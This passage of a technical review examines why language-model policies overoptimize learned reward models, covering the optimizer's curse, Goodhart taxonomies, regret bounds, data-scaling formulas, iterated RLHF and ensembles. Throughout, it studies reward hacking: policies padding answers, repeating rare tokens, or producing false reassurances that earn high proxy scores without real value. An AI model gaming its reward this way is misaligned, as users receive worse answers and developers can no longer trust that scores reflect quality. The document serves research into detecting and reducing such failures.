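This kind of noise therefore disappoints the developer without damaging the policy. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis, where people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. In its simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision-maker expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. The choice does no harm, because the other two options are also worth zero.

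The optimizer's curse weakens as the options become easier to tell apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports an expected disappointment of 0.54 when the true values are one point apart, with people choosing the best option 73% of the time. The disappointment falls to 0.07 when the values are three points apart. The original paper gave 0.22 for the one-point case because of a simulation error.

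### Correcting the scores with a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy starts with a prior, a distribution describing the options' true values before anyone estimates them. The decision-maker combines the prior with each noisy estimate to get a posterior mean, the expected true value given that estimate, and ranks the options by their posterior means.

In the example with equal variances, the posterior mean is half the proxy reward. The response that wins best-of-1,000 then has an expected corrected score of 2.29, which equals its expected true reward, so the gap disappears. But the same response still wins, because halving every score doesn't change their order. The correction changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, a score of 3 with a noise variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while a score of 2.4 with a noise variance of 0.25 shrinks only to 1.92 and now ranks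 higher.

The best argument for blaming the reward comes from a more general result. Best-of-n sampling cannot overoptimize a reward model if every score equals the expected true reward given everything the model can detect about the response. In that case, the selected response's expected true reward equals its expected score. Drawing more responses cannot lower the expected highest score, so it cannot lower the expected true reward either.

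In the earlier example of false reassurances, almost every response that scores +5 has a true reward of −5. The posterior mean for such a response is therefore close to −5, and a developer who used posterior means would avoid the fall without reducing n.

All of this assumes that the prior is right, which a developer cannot check directly because nobody observes the true reward. Suppose the developer assumes a variance of 1 for the true reward when it is really 0.25, and the noise variance is 1. The developer multiplies each score by 0.5 when the right factor is 0.2. Under best-of-1,000, the corrected score then averages 1.81 and the true reward only 0.72, so much of the gap between them remains. In the example of false reassurances, a developer who assumed normal rewards and equally noisy scores would shrink every score by the same factor, so the false reassurances would still score highest.

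Reinforcement learning creates a further difficulty for the data explanation. A prior that describes the reference policy's responses remains suitable for best-of-n, which draws its candidates from that policy. Once training changes the policy, the prior no longer describes the policy's responses. This is the same distribution shift that Ackermann and colleagues describe.

### Specification: a reward that leaves something out

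Lambert blames the metric rather than a failure to generalize, because a policy that overoptimizes really does get better at earning the proxy reward.

Lambert's contrast is about whether the policy generalizes, whereas Ackermann and colleagues ask whether the reward model does. A policy can earn high scores on new prompts because the reward model makes the same mistake on all of them. In one of Lambert's examples, a policy repeats rare tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) because quirks of the reward model's training give them high scores. If the raters never favoured those tokens and the instructions never asked for them, this is generalization error under the definitions used here. Lambert's other example, long and confident answers that are no more helpful, fits specification error better, provided the developers asked raters to judge something other than helpfulness.

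The specification explanation is clearest in a model with no learning. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a world with several attributes that people value and a proxy that counts only some of them. Resources are limited, so a system that has used them all can increase one attribute only by reducing another. They prove that if the system settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could reduce it further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

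This need not be a disaster, since the lowest possible value may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also work out when harm is certain. Roughly, people end up arbitrarily badly off, whichever optimization method the system uses, if changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and if at least one omitted attribute can fall very low.

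The main example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. People's utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement.

For example, suppose no attribute can go below zero, and the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two attributes at 7, for a total utility of 16. As the system raises revenue and engagement together at the expense of the other two, utility climbs to 20, when all four equal 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and the other two reach zero.

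The proxy worked well for the first part of this path. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility people gain from it per unit of resource. They prove that a suitable proxy built on the most sensitive attributes guarantees improvement near the starting point, provided the system does not waste resources. Revenue and engagement are the most sensitive attributes at the start, so they are the right two to count. Beyond the point where all four attributes equal 5, they become the least sensitive, and the same proxy becomes harmful.

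Diversity and well-being mattered from the beginning, and the designers left them out of the proxy. That is a reason to doubt that optimization turned a good proxy into a bad one, as someone who counts optimization as a separate source of error could claim.

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies is to forbid the system from changing the omitted attributes, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the numerical example, this prevents harm but also rules out any improvement, because raising revenue or engagement would take resources from the two omitted attributes. Another is to update the proxy regularly, which can work if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to respond.

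The specification explanation does not fit Gao and colleagues' experiment, because the gold score was the goal by definition. In their view, a proxy that fails to use relevant features behaves much like one whose designers omitted them. But any such omission in their experiment came from what the proxy learned, not from what the experimenters asked for.

### Four versions of Goodhart's law

These explanations partly match a well-known classification. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a measure can break its connection to a goal. The last column of the table matches each of the four to the accepted sources of error.

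| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Closest source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects noise | Label or data error |
| Extremal | The highest scores lie where the usual relationship no longer holds | Generalization error |
| Causal | Acting on the measure fails to affect the goal | Generalization or specification error |
| Adversarial | An agent with other goals takes advantage of the measure | No close match |

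Extremal failures can occur because the assumed relationship was too simple all along, like the straight line in the example about length, or because the relationship itself changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Gao and colleagues blame most of the fall on out-of-distribution failures, which they class as extremal and link to the β term in their formulas. They think regressional failure accounts for the smaller difference between the initial slopes of the proxy and gold scores. Their interpretation favours generalization error as the cause of the fall in their experiment.

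Causal failure is harder to classify. Gao and colleagues give the example that informative answers tend to be long. A reward model may learn to reward length, and a policy that pads its answers will then score better without being more informative. The cause is bad generalization by the reward model if the raters' labels were right, but specification error if the developer told raters to reward length.

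The gold score can fall without causal failure, though. Manheim and Garrabrant say that causal failure requires an intervention, and that selection alone leads to regressional or extremal failure instead. Best-of-n only selects among responses the reference policy has already written, yet Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall there too.

Adversarial failure fits the three sources worst. Noise or a badly fitted curve can mislead a search process that has no goals, but adversarial failure requires an agent that responds to the measure in pursuit of a different goal. The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* raises a related objection, that this category refers to agents while the others are mostly statistical. Manheim replied in a comment that failures involving several agents are really single-agent failures caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. If so, one could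 still trace the harm to noise or bad generalization, but the agent's goal would remain part of the explanation. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial failure in their experiment, because they considered their models too weak for it.

The same post argues that regressional failure is not an example of Goodhart's law, because the measure works as well at high scores as it did before. The calculation with normal noise supports this, since each extra point of proxy reward corresponds to k points of true reward at every level.

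### If it is an ordinary error, which one is it?

One objection is that people who call overoptimization an ordinary reward error cannot agree on which error it is. In the straight-line example, one can call it a generalization error, because the reward model learned from short answers and then had to judge long ones. One can also call it a data error, because nobody collected comparisons at the lengths the policy eventually reached, or a specification error, because the designer chose a reward that could not express "too long".

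Each diagnosis also has a repair that works. The developer can reweight the old comparisons, collect new ones from the current policy, or add an x² term to the reward model. A successful repair therefore does not identify a single source of the error.

However, disagreement about which flaw caused the fall is not evidence that none of them did, and experiments can rule some out. Gao and colleagues' design excludes specification and label error, and the calculation with normal noise shows that simple noise would not have lowered the gold score. That leaves generalization error, made worse by small reward models and limited data, as by far the best candidate in their experiment. A developer of a real product may face all the errors at once.

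A more serious problem is that the general claim may be true by definition. A perfect proxy cannot produce a fall in true value, so any fall implies some error in the reward, and no experiment could show otherwise. Only the specific explanations can turn out to be false, and none covers every case. Independent normal noise produces no fall, Gao and colleagues found a fall without specification error, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's system does harm without learning anything that could fail to generalize.

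## The case that optimization multiplies errors and adds none

A third group of researchers treats harm as the product of reward error and optimization pressure. The larger either one is, the more harm the other does, and if either is zero there is no harm. On this view, the question of whether the reward or the optimization caused a harm may have no single answer.

### An amplifier in two reviews and a formula

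Liu and colleagues describe amplification in terms of regret, the difference in true reward between the best available policy and the one chosen. They argue that optimization can turn a small average estimation error into a large regret. They do not list optimization as a separate error, and they consider understanding how errors grow under optimization one of the most important open problems in the field.

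In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) make amplification one of three components of their Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Objective compression means that a single score stands for many things people value, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may get the same score. Optimization amplification is the search pressure that drives the policy into the score's blind spots. Evaluator–policy co-adaptation means that the policy and its evaluator adapt to each other during training and settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

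Compression alone doesn't explain why the policy would favor the fabricated argument, since both answers score the same. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a high score takes less computation to earn in a blind spot. Overoptimization doesn't require co-adaptation, because Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall while the proxy stayed fixed. Wang and colleagues also call reward hacking inevitable when developers optimize a compressed reward, but this is too strong, because *Catastrophic Goodhart* describes imperfect rewards that cause no fall in true utility.

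*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* contains a formula in which error and pressure literally multiply. Suppose the learned reward is α·q + (1−α)·s, where q is a response's true quality and s is a feature that raters happened to reward but that has no value in itself. If β is the coefficient of the KL penalty, the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty gives each response y a probability proportional to

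π_ref(y) · exp( [α·q(y) + (1−α)·s(y)] / β )

Other things being equal, one extra point of the worthless feature makes a response exp((1−α)/β) times as probable. The reward's error is 1−α and the optimization pressure is 1/β, so doubling either has the same effect on this factor. With α = 0.9, the factor is about 1.1 at β = 1 and about 148 at β = 0.02. If the reward is right (α = 1), the factor is 1 at any pressure. For any reward, it approaches 1 as the penalty β grows.

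### Distance times error

Offline learning, which means learning from a fixed set of data, has a standard guarantee of the same form. It limits regret to an estimation term times a coverage term. The estimation term measures how inaccurate the learned reward is on the data, and the coverage term is larger when the data represent the policy under study poorly.

A short derivation shows why the two multiply. Let e be the proxy reward minus the true reward, and let w be a response's probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The average of e over the optimized policy's responses equals the average of w·e over the reference policy's. Optimization therefore widens the gap between proxy and true reward by the average of (w−1)·e over the reference policy's responses. Because w−1 averages zero there, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

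growth of the gap ≤ √(average of (w−1)²) · (standard deviation of e)

If the policy has not moved, w is 1 for every response and the gap cannot grow, however bad the reward is. If the standard deviation of e is zero, the proxy differs from the true reward only by a constant. A constant cannot change the ranking of responses, so no amount of optimization widens the gap. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a similar bound on the true reward, which subtracts √((1−r²)·χ²), where r is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the original policy and χ² is the average of (w−1)².

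For best-of-n, the average of (w−1)² is at most (n−1)²/(2n−1). In the example of false reassurances, which make up 0.1% of responses and which the reward model overrates by 10 points, the standard deviation of e is 0.316. The bound then compares with the actual numbers as follows:

| n | Distance moved, √(average of (w−1)²) | Most the gap can grow | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
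| 50 | 4.92 | 1.56 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 22.3 | 7.06 | 6.31 |

The bound is loose at n = 50 and fairly tight at n = 1,000. It limits only the gap, though, and the gap can grow without the true reward falling, as it does with independent normal noise. The pattern of the errors determines how close the damage comes to the maximum set by the product.

### The bound for preference data

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a guarantee of this kind for human comparisons. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response. After n comparisons, their method produces a policy whose shortfall from the best policy is, with probability at least 1−δ, no more than

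C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²·n) ) · ‖ Σ^(−1/2) · (φ* − v) ‖

This formula leaves out a small correction for features that the comparisons do not determine. C is a constant, and γ depends on how large rewards can be. The square root is the estimation term, which shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The rest is the coverage term, in which φ* is the average features of the best policy's responses and v is a reference point that the analyst chooses. The matrix Σ records how much the two responses in each comparison differed along each feature. The coverage term is large if raters seldom saw pairs that differed in the way φ* differs from v.

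Suppose a reward has a single feature, whether a response cites a source. The best policy always cites one, v stands for never citing one, and in only 1% of the compared pairs does one response cite a source while the other doesn't. Then Σ is 0.01 and the coverage term is 1/√0.01 = 10. With 100,000 comparisons, the bound is the same as with 1,000 comparisons in which every pair differs on this feature, because √(1/100,000) × 10 = √(1/1,000). In this example, poor coverage and a shortage of useful comparisons are therefore two descriptions of the same quantity.

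If the estimation term is zero and the coverage term is finite, the shortfall is zero. The guarantee also holds when the trained policy is compared with a policy other than the best one. If that policy is the reference policy and v is the average features of its responses, the coverage term is zero, so the trained policy is at least as good as the reference policy however poor the estimates are. At the other extreme of coverage, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that when the best policy depends on actions absent from the data, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that produced the data.

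In Zhu and colleagues' bound, coverage describes the policy the developer wants to reach, while optimization pressure describes how far training actually goes. The two are connected because developers can choose a less ambitious target. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats coverage as a separate factor and notes that moving the target policy back toward the one that produced the data lowers the coverage factor but also reduces performance somewhat.

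Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same product, so the product is not just the result of a loose proof. For suitable features and enough comparisons, every algorithm has some problem on which its shortfall is at least a constant times the coverage limit times √(d/n).

### The same data with a different optimizer

The guarantee applies to a pessimistic method, which scores each policy by the lowest value consistent with the comparisons. The usual greedy method picks the policy with the highest fitted reward. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible actions in which the greedy policy falls short by at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons it learns from. On the same problem, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

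*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives the general conditions behind this contrast. The greedy guarantee requires data that cover every policy the method might choose, because the method could select an overrated response anywhere. The pessimistic guarantee requires data that cover only the policy it competes with. But pessimism also requires developers to know in advance roughly how far the reward model's form departs from the truth.

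Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, find both too little and too much optimization in a single bound. Let C now be their coverage coefficient, the average of w over the responses of the policy that best-of-n competes with, and let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then once n is large enough the regret of best-of-n is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

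C/n + √(n·ε²)

The term C/n is the loss from drawing too few responses to find a good one, which is close to optimization error in the old learning-theory sense. The term √(n·ε²) is the loss from overoptimization, and it is again pressure times error. The n that minimizes the sum is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so cutting ε to an eighth of its size makes the best n four times larger. Nobody can say that a given n is too large without knowing how wrong the reward is. Huang and colleagues add that developers may have no way of knowing at what n the harm begins, especially for an individual prompt.

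### Dividing the blame for one bad result

The example of false reassurances shows what happens when someone tries to divide the blame. These are the expected true rewards with the flawed reward model and with a corrected one:

| | n = 50 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed reward | 1.90 | −1.97 |
| Corrected reward | 2.25 | 3.24 |

A developer who starts from −1.97 gains 5.21 points by correcting the reward or 3.87 by lowering n to 50. Doing both gains 4.22, but would gain 9.08 if the two causes contributed separately. Doing both gains less than correcting the reward alone because a developer with a good reward model benefits from drawing more responses.

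The gain from each change depends on which one the developer makes first. Lowering n gains 3.87 if it comes first, but loses 0.99 if the reward is already right. Correcting the reward gains 5.21 if it comes first and 0.35 if it comes second.

One could average over the two orders, as the Shapley value in game theory does. That would attribute 2.78 points to the reward and 1.44 to n. But this split assumes that 50 is the right n for comparison, and the arithmetic can't settle whether to use 50 or 1. With n = 1 as the benchmark, the same method attributes 2.61 points to the reward and −0.64 to n, so lowering n would count as harmful on balance.

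The average loss from the flaw at each n is the chance that the pool contains a false reassurance times the points lost when one is selected, or (1 − 0.999ⁿ) · (mₙ + 5), where mₙ is the expected largest of n standard normal draws. When optimization pressure is light (small n), this is about 0.001 · n · (mₙ + 5), the share of bad responses times the number of draws times the points lost. At n = 50, the approximation gives 0.36 and the exact figure is 0.35. At n = 1,000, the approximation gives 8.24 and the exact figure is 5.21, because the chance of finding a false reassurance cannot exceed 100%.

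The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the general argument in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), which discusses attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment. If two people build a wall by each laying bricks, we can count how many each has laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't measure how much of the wall each of them built. Causes have separate shares when their effects add up, but not when the effect of one depends on the other.

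Lewontin also pointed out that a statistical division of variation describes a particular population and may not hold in another. If a group of developers all draw 1,000 responses, some with the flawed reward model and some with the corrected one, all the differences in their results come from the reward model. If another group all use the flawed model but draw different numbers of responses, all the differences come from the number drawn, even though the mechanism is the same in both groups.

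Lewontin's argument rules out fixed shares of blame, but it does not prevent anyone from measuring what a particular change would achieve.

### What the other two camps reply

People who count optimization as a separate source can accept all this and reply that developers choose the optimization settings and can choose badly. Liu and colleagues note that tuning the KL penalty can materially change how the final model behaves. Zhu and colleagues' four-action problem supports this reply better than the table does, because the comparisons and the fitted reward are identical and only the rule for choosing a policy differs. Even so, whether a setting is bad depends on the reward being optimized. Drawing 1,000 responses is a bad choice with the flawed reward, but once the reward is corrected, it is better than drawing 50.

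People who blame the reward reply that optimization is not a source of error, because it adds none when the reward is correct. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* proves a version of this. If the reward equals true quality and the goal stays the same, RLHF of any strength does not lower expected welfare. The table shows the same asymmetry, which the word "product" tends to hide. More pressure adds 0.99 points when the reward is right, whereas the flaw lowers the true reward at both values of n.

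However, the condition that the goal stays the same matters. The same paper considers a reward that weighs several criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and whose right weights may change after training. If the new weights favour a different response, a strongly optimized policy does worse on average than an ideal system that picks the best of the original model's possible responses once the weights are known. Those who blame the reward can call this a specification error, since the training reward used weights that later proved wrong, but the size of the loss still depends on β.

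## Does more or better-placed data remove the damage?

If overoptimization comes from errors in the reward, developers should be able to reduce it by collecting better comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that larger datasets helped, but they could not find a simple formula for how much. How much more data can help depends on how quickly extra comparisons reduce overoptimization and on whose responses the raters compare.

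### How much gain a dataset can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a formula. Let M be the number of comparisons, and let K be the largest KL divergence from the reference policy that the developer allows. The achievable gain in true reward then grows roughly as

√( min(log M, K) )

The smaller of log M and K sets the limit. When the KL divergence K is small, the gain grows with its square root, as it does at the start of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curves. Once K passes log M, only more comparisons can raise the limit.

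The proof uses a simplified world. There is a large stock of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of them suitable as answers. The experimenter chooses which pairs to compare without knowing the rewards. The reference policy also knows nothing about the rewards, so its responses are worth μ on average. A policy that has seen the comparisons can do better, but its average gain is at most

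σ · √( 2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)) )

One half of the proof uses K to bound the gain. The reference policy chooses without information about the rewards, so the reward of its response is a normal draw, and very high values are rare. To get high values more often, a policy has to favor some responses more than the reference policy does, which adds KL divergence. By a standard inequality, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). It holds even for a policy with access to every true reward.

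The other half deals with M, the number of comparisons. These involve at most 2M different responses. The policy has learned nothing about any other response, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. Any gain must come from suitable responses that appeared in a comparison, and on average there are at most 2pM of these. The best of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2·log N) on average, which gives the second limit, apart from the 1 inside the logarithm. This limit holds for any amount of optimization and any way of learning from the comparisons.

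Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the limit. Their method compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals their full ranking. The policy then draws a random group of suitable responses, as large as K allows, and returns the best one. Because this ranks only about √(2M) responses instead of 2M, the logarithm is about half as large, and the gain is smaller by a factor of about √2. If the labels are noisy, the share of comparisons each response wins can replace the exact ranking, and the gain grows in the same way.

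The practical consequence is that the useful amount of optimization grows very slowly with data. The table applies the formula to an invented case with σ = 1 and p = 1%:

| Comparisons | KL at which the limit stops rising (nats) | Best-of-n with that KL | Largest possible average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | n ≈ 56 | 2.47 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | n ≈ 550 | 3.26 |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | n ≈ 5,400 | 3.90 |
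| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | n ≈ 54,000 | 4.45 |

Each tenfold increase in data adds about 2.3 nats to the useful KL budget. In best-of-n, ten times as many comparisons therefore justify drawing about ten times as many responses. Each further increase helps less, however, and a thousand times more data less than doubles the total gain.

### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and had the gold model label 300 pairs of responses to each. They trained the proxies on datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They made the datasets larger by adding prompts, so the smallest covers only two prompts and the larger ones are also more varied.

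They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats by the usual formula) and recorded each proxy's highest average gold score at any n. They fitted four curves to these peaks for ten proxies of the smallest size. R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for.

| The peak gain grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
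| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The data cannot distinguish the first two curves at this size. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) is almost a straight line when plotted against log M, so the two curves, if matched at both ends, differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, log M fitted slightly better (0.954 against 0.951), but again not significantly. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better.

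The experiment gives good evidence against growth in proportion to M or √M, so the returns to data diminish quickly whichever of the first two curves is right. It gives less support to the theory behind the formula. All the test prompts and responses were new to the proxies. In the simplified world, a comparison gives no information about responses outside the dataset, so the theory, taken literally, would predict no gain on the test responses. The fits also test the advice to set K near log M only indirectly, because they concern the height of the peak and not the KL divergence at which it occurs.

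In this experiment, Aouad and colleagues used no human labels and trained no policy. Besides best-of-n, they tried a method that imitates reinforcement learning by giving more weight to high-scoring responses in the fixed pool of 8,192. They name human preferences and policy training as the next things to test.

The formula also predicts a plateau where Gao and colleagues saw a fall. It limits how much a policy can gain but not how much it can lose. In the construction that comes close to the limit, the proxy reward is each response's expected true reward given the comparisons. Best-of-n cannot overoptimize such a proxy, by the earlier argument about posterior means, and going beyond log M would achieve nothing.

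The theorem supports the view that the reward is to blame, because even a small dataset does no harm if the reward model draws the right conclusions from it. Those who see optimization as an amplifier can point out that the right amount of optimization depends on the data. But the two combine as a minimum, not a product, so increasing either optimization (K) or data (M) doesn't help while the other is the limit. The theorem gives less support to the view that optimization is a separate source of error, because optimization does no harm in it. Proponents of that view can still reply that real reward models fall short of this ideal, so a developer with any finite dataset has to decide when to stop optimizing.

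### When a small average error is enough

More data usually makes the reward model more accurate on average. Whether that is enough depends on how far the policy can move.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward model is exact except that it gives a score of 1 to a worthless response, which the reference policy writes once in a million times. The reward model's mean squared error ε² is one millionth, so ε is 0.001. A policy that learns to give this response every time still has a true reward of zero.

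Now suppose the developer considers only policies that make no response more than ten times as likely as before. A policy's coverage coefficient, C, is the average factor by which it has made its own responses more likely, and the average size of the reward model's error on that policy is at most √(C·ε²). C is at most 10 for the permitted policies, so the reward model's estimate for each is off by at most 0.0032. The permitted policy with the highest proxy reward is therefore at most 0.0063 worse than the best permitted policy, since the estimate could be too high for one and too low for the other. For the policy that always gives the worthless response, C is a million, so the error bound is 1, which guarantees nothing.

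Huang and colleagues prove that this dependence is unavoidable. For any method of choosing a response, and any limit on C of at least 16 that some policy reaches, there is a problem on which the method does worse than a policy within that limit by at least ¼·√(C·ε²). On some problems, the loss of best-of-n also grows at least in proportion to √(n·ε²), ignoring logarithms, even though a good policy exists close to the reference policy. A low average error therefore guarantees low regret only if there is also a limit on how far the policy moves.

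Extra data raises that limit slowly here too. In Zhu and colleagues' bound, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. If ε shrinks at the same rate, the n that minimizes Huang and colleagues' bound for best-of-n grows with the cube root of M, so a thousand times more data justifies drawing only ten times as many responses. In Aouad and colleagues' formula, the same increase in data justifies drawing about a thousand times as many. The two results are not directly comparable, because Huang and colleagues guarantee worst-case performance while Aouad and colleagues describe the best that anyone could achieve. In both, the KL divergence that a developer can usefully allow grows only with log M.

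The optimizer also affects how much extra data helps. Huang and colleagues propose a pessimistic alternative to best-of-n that sets the number of draws separately from how strongly it favours high scores. Its guarantee does not get worse as the number of draws increases. If ε² shrinks in proportion to 1/M, halving the guaranteed loss takes about four times as much data with this method and about eight times as much with best-of-n. On a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the pessimistic method did not deteriorate with the same reward model.

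Like Zhu and colleagues' four-action problem, this supports the view that optimization can be a separate source of error, although the best setting for the pessimistic method still depends on C and ε.

### Labelling what the policy now writes

Comparing the reference policy's responses is an inefficient way to find rare errors. Raters would need about 500,000 random comparisons to expect to see the one-in-a-million response once. If training has made the policy give that response half the time, ten comparisons of the current policy's responses would almost certainly include it.

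Developers can take advantage of this with iterated RLHF. They optimize a policy, ask raters to compare its responses, train a new reward model and optimize again. Ackermann and colleagues use importance weighting for a similar purpose, but they reuse old labels.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* ran four such rounds. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. The proxies had 70 million parameters in the main runs, and the policy had 410 million. The policy trained for 6,000 steps per round. The researchers repeated nearly every version eight times with different random seeds.

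After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence in every version that restarted the policy from the reference policy each round. The most informative version trained each new reward model only on the latest round of comparisons. That reward model had no more data than the first one, but the gold model had labelled different responses, and the gold score no longer collapsed.

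The amount of data also mattered. The best version kept the comparisons from every round, so its last reward model learned from about four times as many. Its advantage was clearest between 50 and 200 nats. Part of that advantage may reflect how little data the first round used, which was below the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues found in a different setup.

These results are the best evidence in this section that the damage comes from the reward model. If optimization pressure were a separate source of error, it should have kept causing the collapse however well the labels were placed. But some overoptimization remained after four rounds in every version. In each round, fresh labels corrected the reward model on the kinds of responses the policy had already produced, but further training moved the policy beyond them, and the full distributions of proxy and gold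 scores drew apart again at high KL divergence.

Fresh labels also failed to repair a policy that had already overoptimized. In one version, each round continued from the last round's policy instead of restarting. That policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A version that combined its data in the same way but restarted the policy each time improved in every round. The researchers attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's responses, which leaves later training with few different responses to learn from. Someone who counts optimization as a separate source of error can fairly call this damage to the policy, because correcting the reward afterwards did not undo it, though the first flawed reward may still have been the original cause.

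### The predicted gain from several rounds

Gao and colleagues had predicted in advance how much several rounds should help. Their reinforcement learning formula gives the gold score at distance d as d·(α − β·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and β is a fitted coefficient, not the KL penalty. Suppose that the developer covers the same total distance in k equal rounds and retrains the reward model before each one. Each round gains (d/k)·(α − β·log(d/k)), and together they gain

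d · (α − β·log d + β·log k)

The benefit of k rounds over a single round is β·d·log k. The second round adds 0.69·β·d, the third adds 0.41·β·d, and the fourth adds 0.29·β·d. The benefit does not depend on α, so in Gao and colleagues' interpretation, repeated rounds do not reduce the shortfall that comes from selecting noise.

These diminishing returns resemble the levelling-off after three rounds in the later experiment, but that is weak support for the formula. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Under those assumptions, a developer who stopped every round at its peak would gain as much in the fourth round as in the first. In the most successful versions of the experiment, the distances did not add up because the policy went back to the start each round. The version that continued from the previous policy comes closer to the assumption,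 and it did badly. However, each of its rounds was long enough to cause overoptimization, and the formula's benefit comes from keeping rounds short. Gao and colleagues expected the prediction to fail beyond some number of rounds.

Developers can also collect labels continuously and choose comparisons where the reward model's predictions are uncertain. Asghari, Chute and colleagues did this with Google's Gemma models in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) and needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. They extrapolate that the advantage would reach a factor of 1,000 at a million labels. Their method also changes how the policy trains, so the tenfold saving is not due to better-placed labels alone. The method falls outside Aouad and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the experimenter chooses the pairs without information about the rewards. Even if each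 comparison counted as ten in the theorem's setting, the useful budget would grow by only about 2.3 nats.

### Reward models that agree until the policy moves

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) tested how fully a fixed set of human preferences determines the reward. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then trained each one as a reward model five times, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering users helpfully, and writing factually accurate summaries of news articles.

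The 25 reward models were nearly interchangeable on familiar data. The largest ones, with 3 billion parameters, predicted held-out preferences between Reddit summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. They disagreed much more about the responses that optimization selects. On the Reddit and helpfulness tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses, out of the same 16, more than half the time. The response that one model scored highest scored much lower with the others. Larger reward models did not remove this gap, and reinforcement learning widened the disagreement, especially when the KL penalty was small.

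All 25 reward models had the same instructions and labels, so neither can explain why they disagree. The preferences did not determine how to score responses that were rare or absent in the data. This is strong evidence for generalization error. Reward models with almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons also led to different policies, so a developer cannot use that accuracy to decide how hard to optimize.

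An ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, should help if their errors differ. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five at a time. They used best-of-n to select Reddit summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare each selected summary with one from the reference policy. The larger model scored the selected summary higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% when an ensemble from a shared pretraining run did, and 90% when an ensemble from separate pretraining runs did. With reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores often fell when the policy trained against a single reward model. They fell much less often with ensembles from separate pretraining runs, and only when the ensemble's members were the smallest size.

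That larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also judged the policy's outputs with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on that data. PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from the reference policy.

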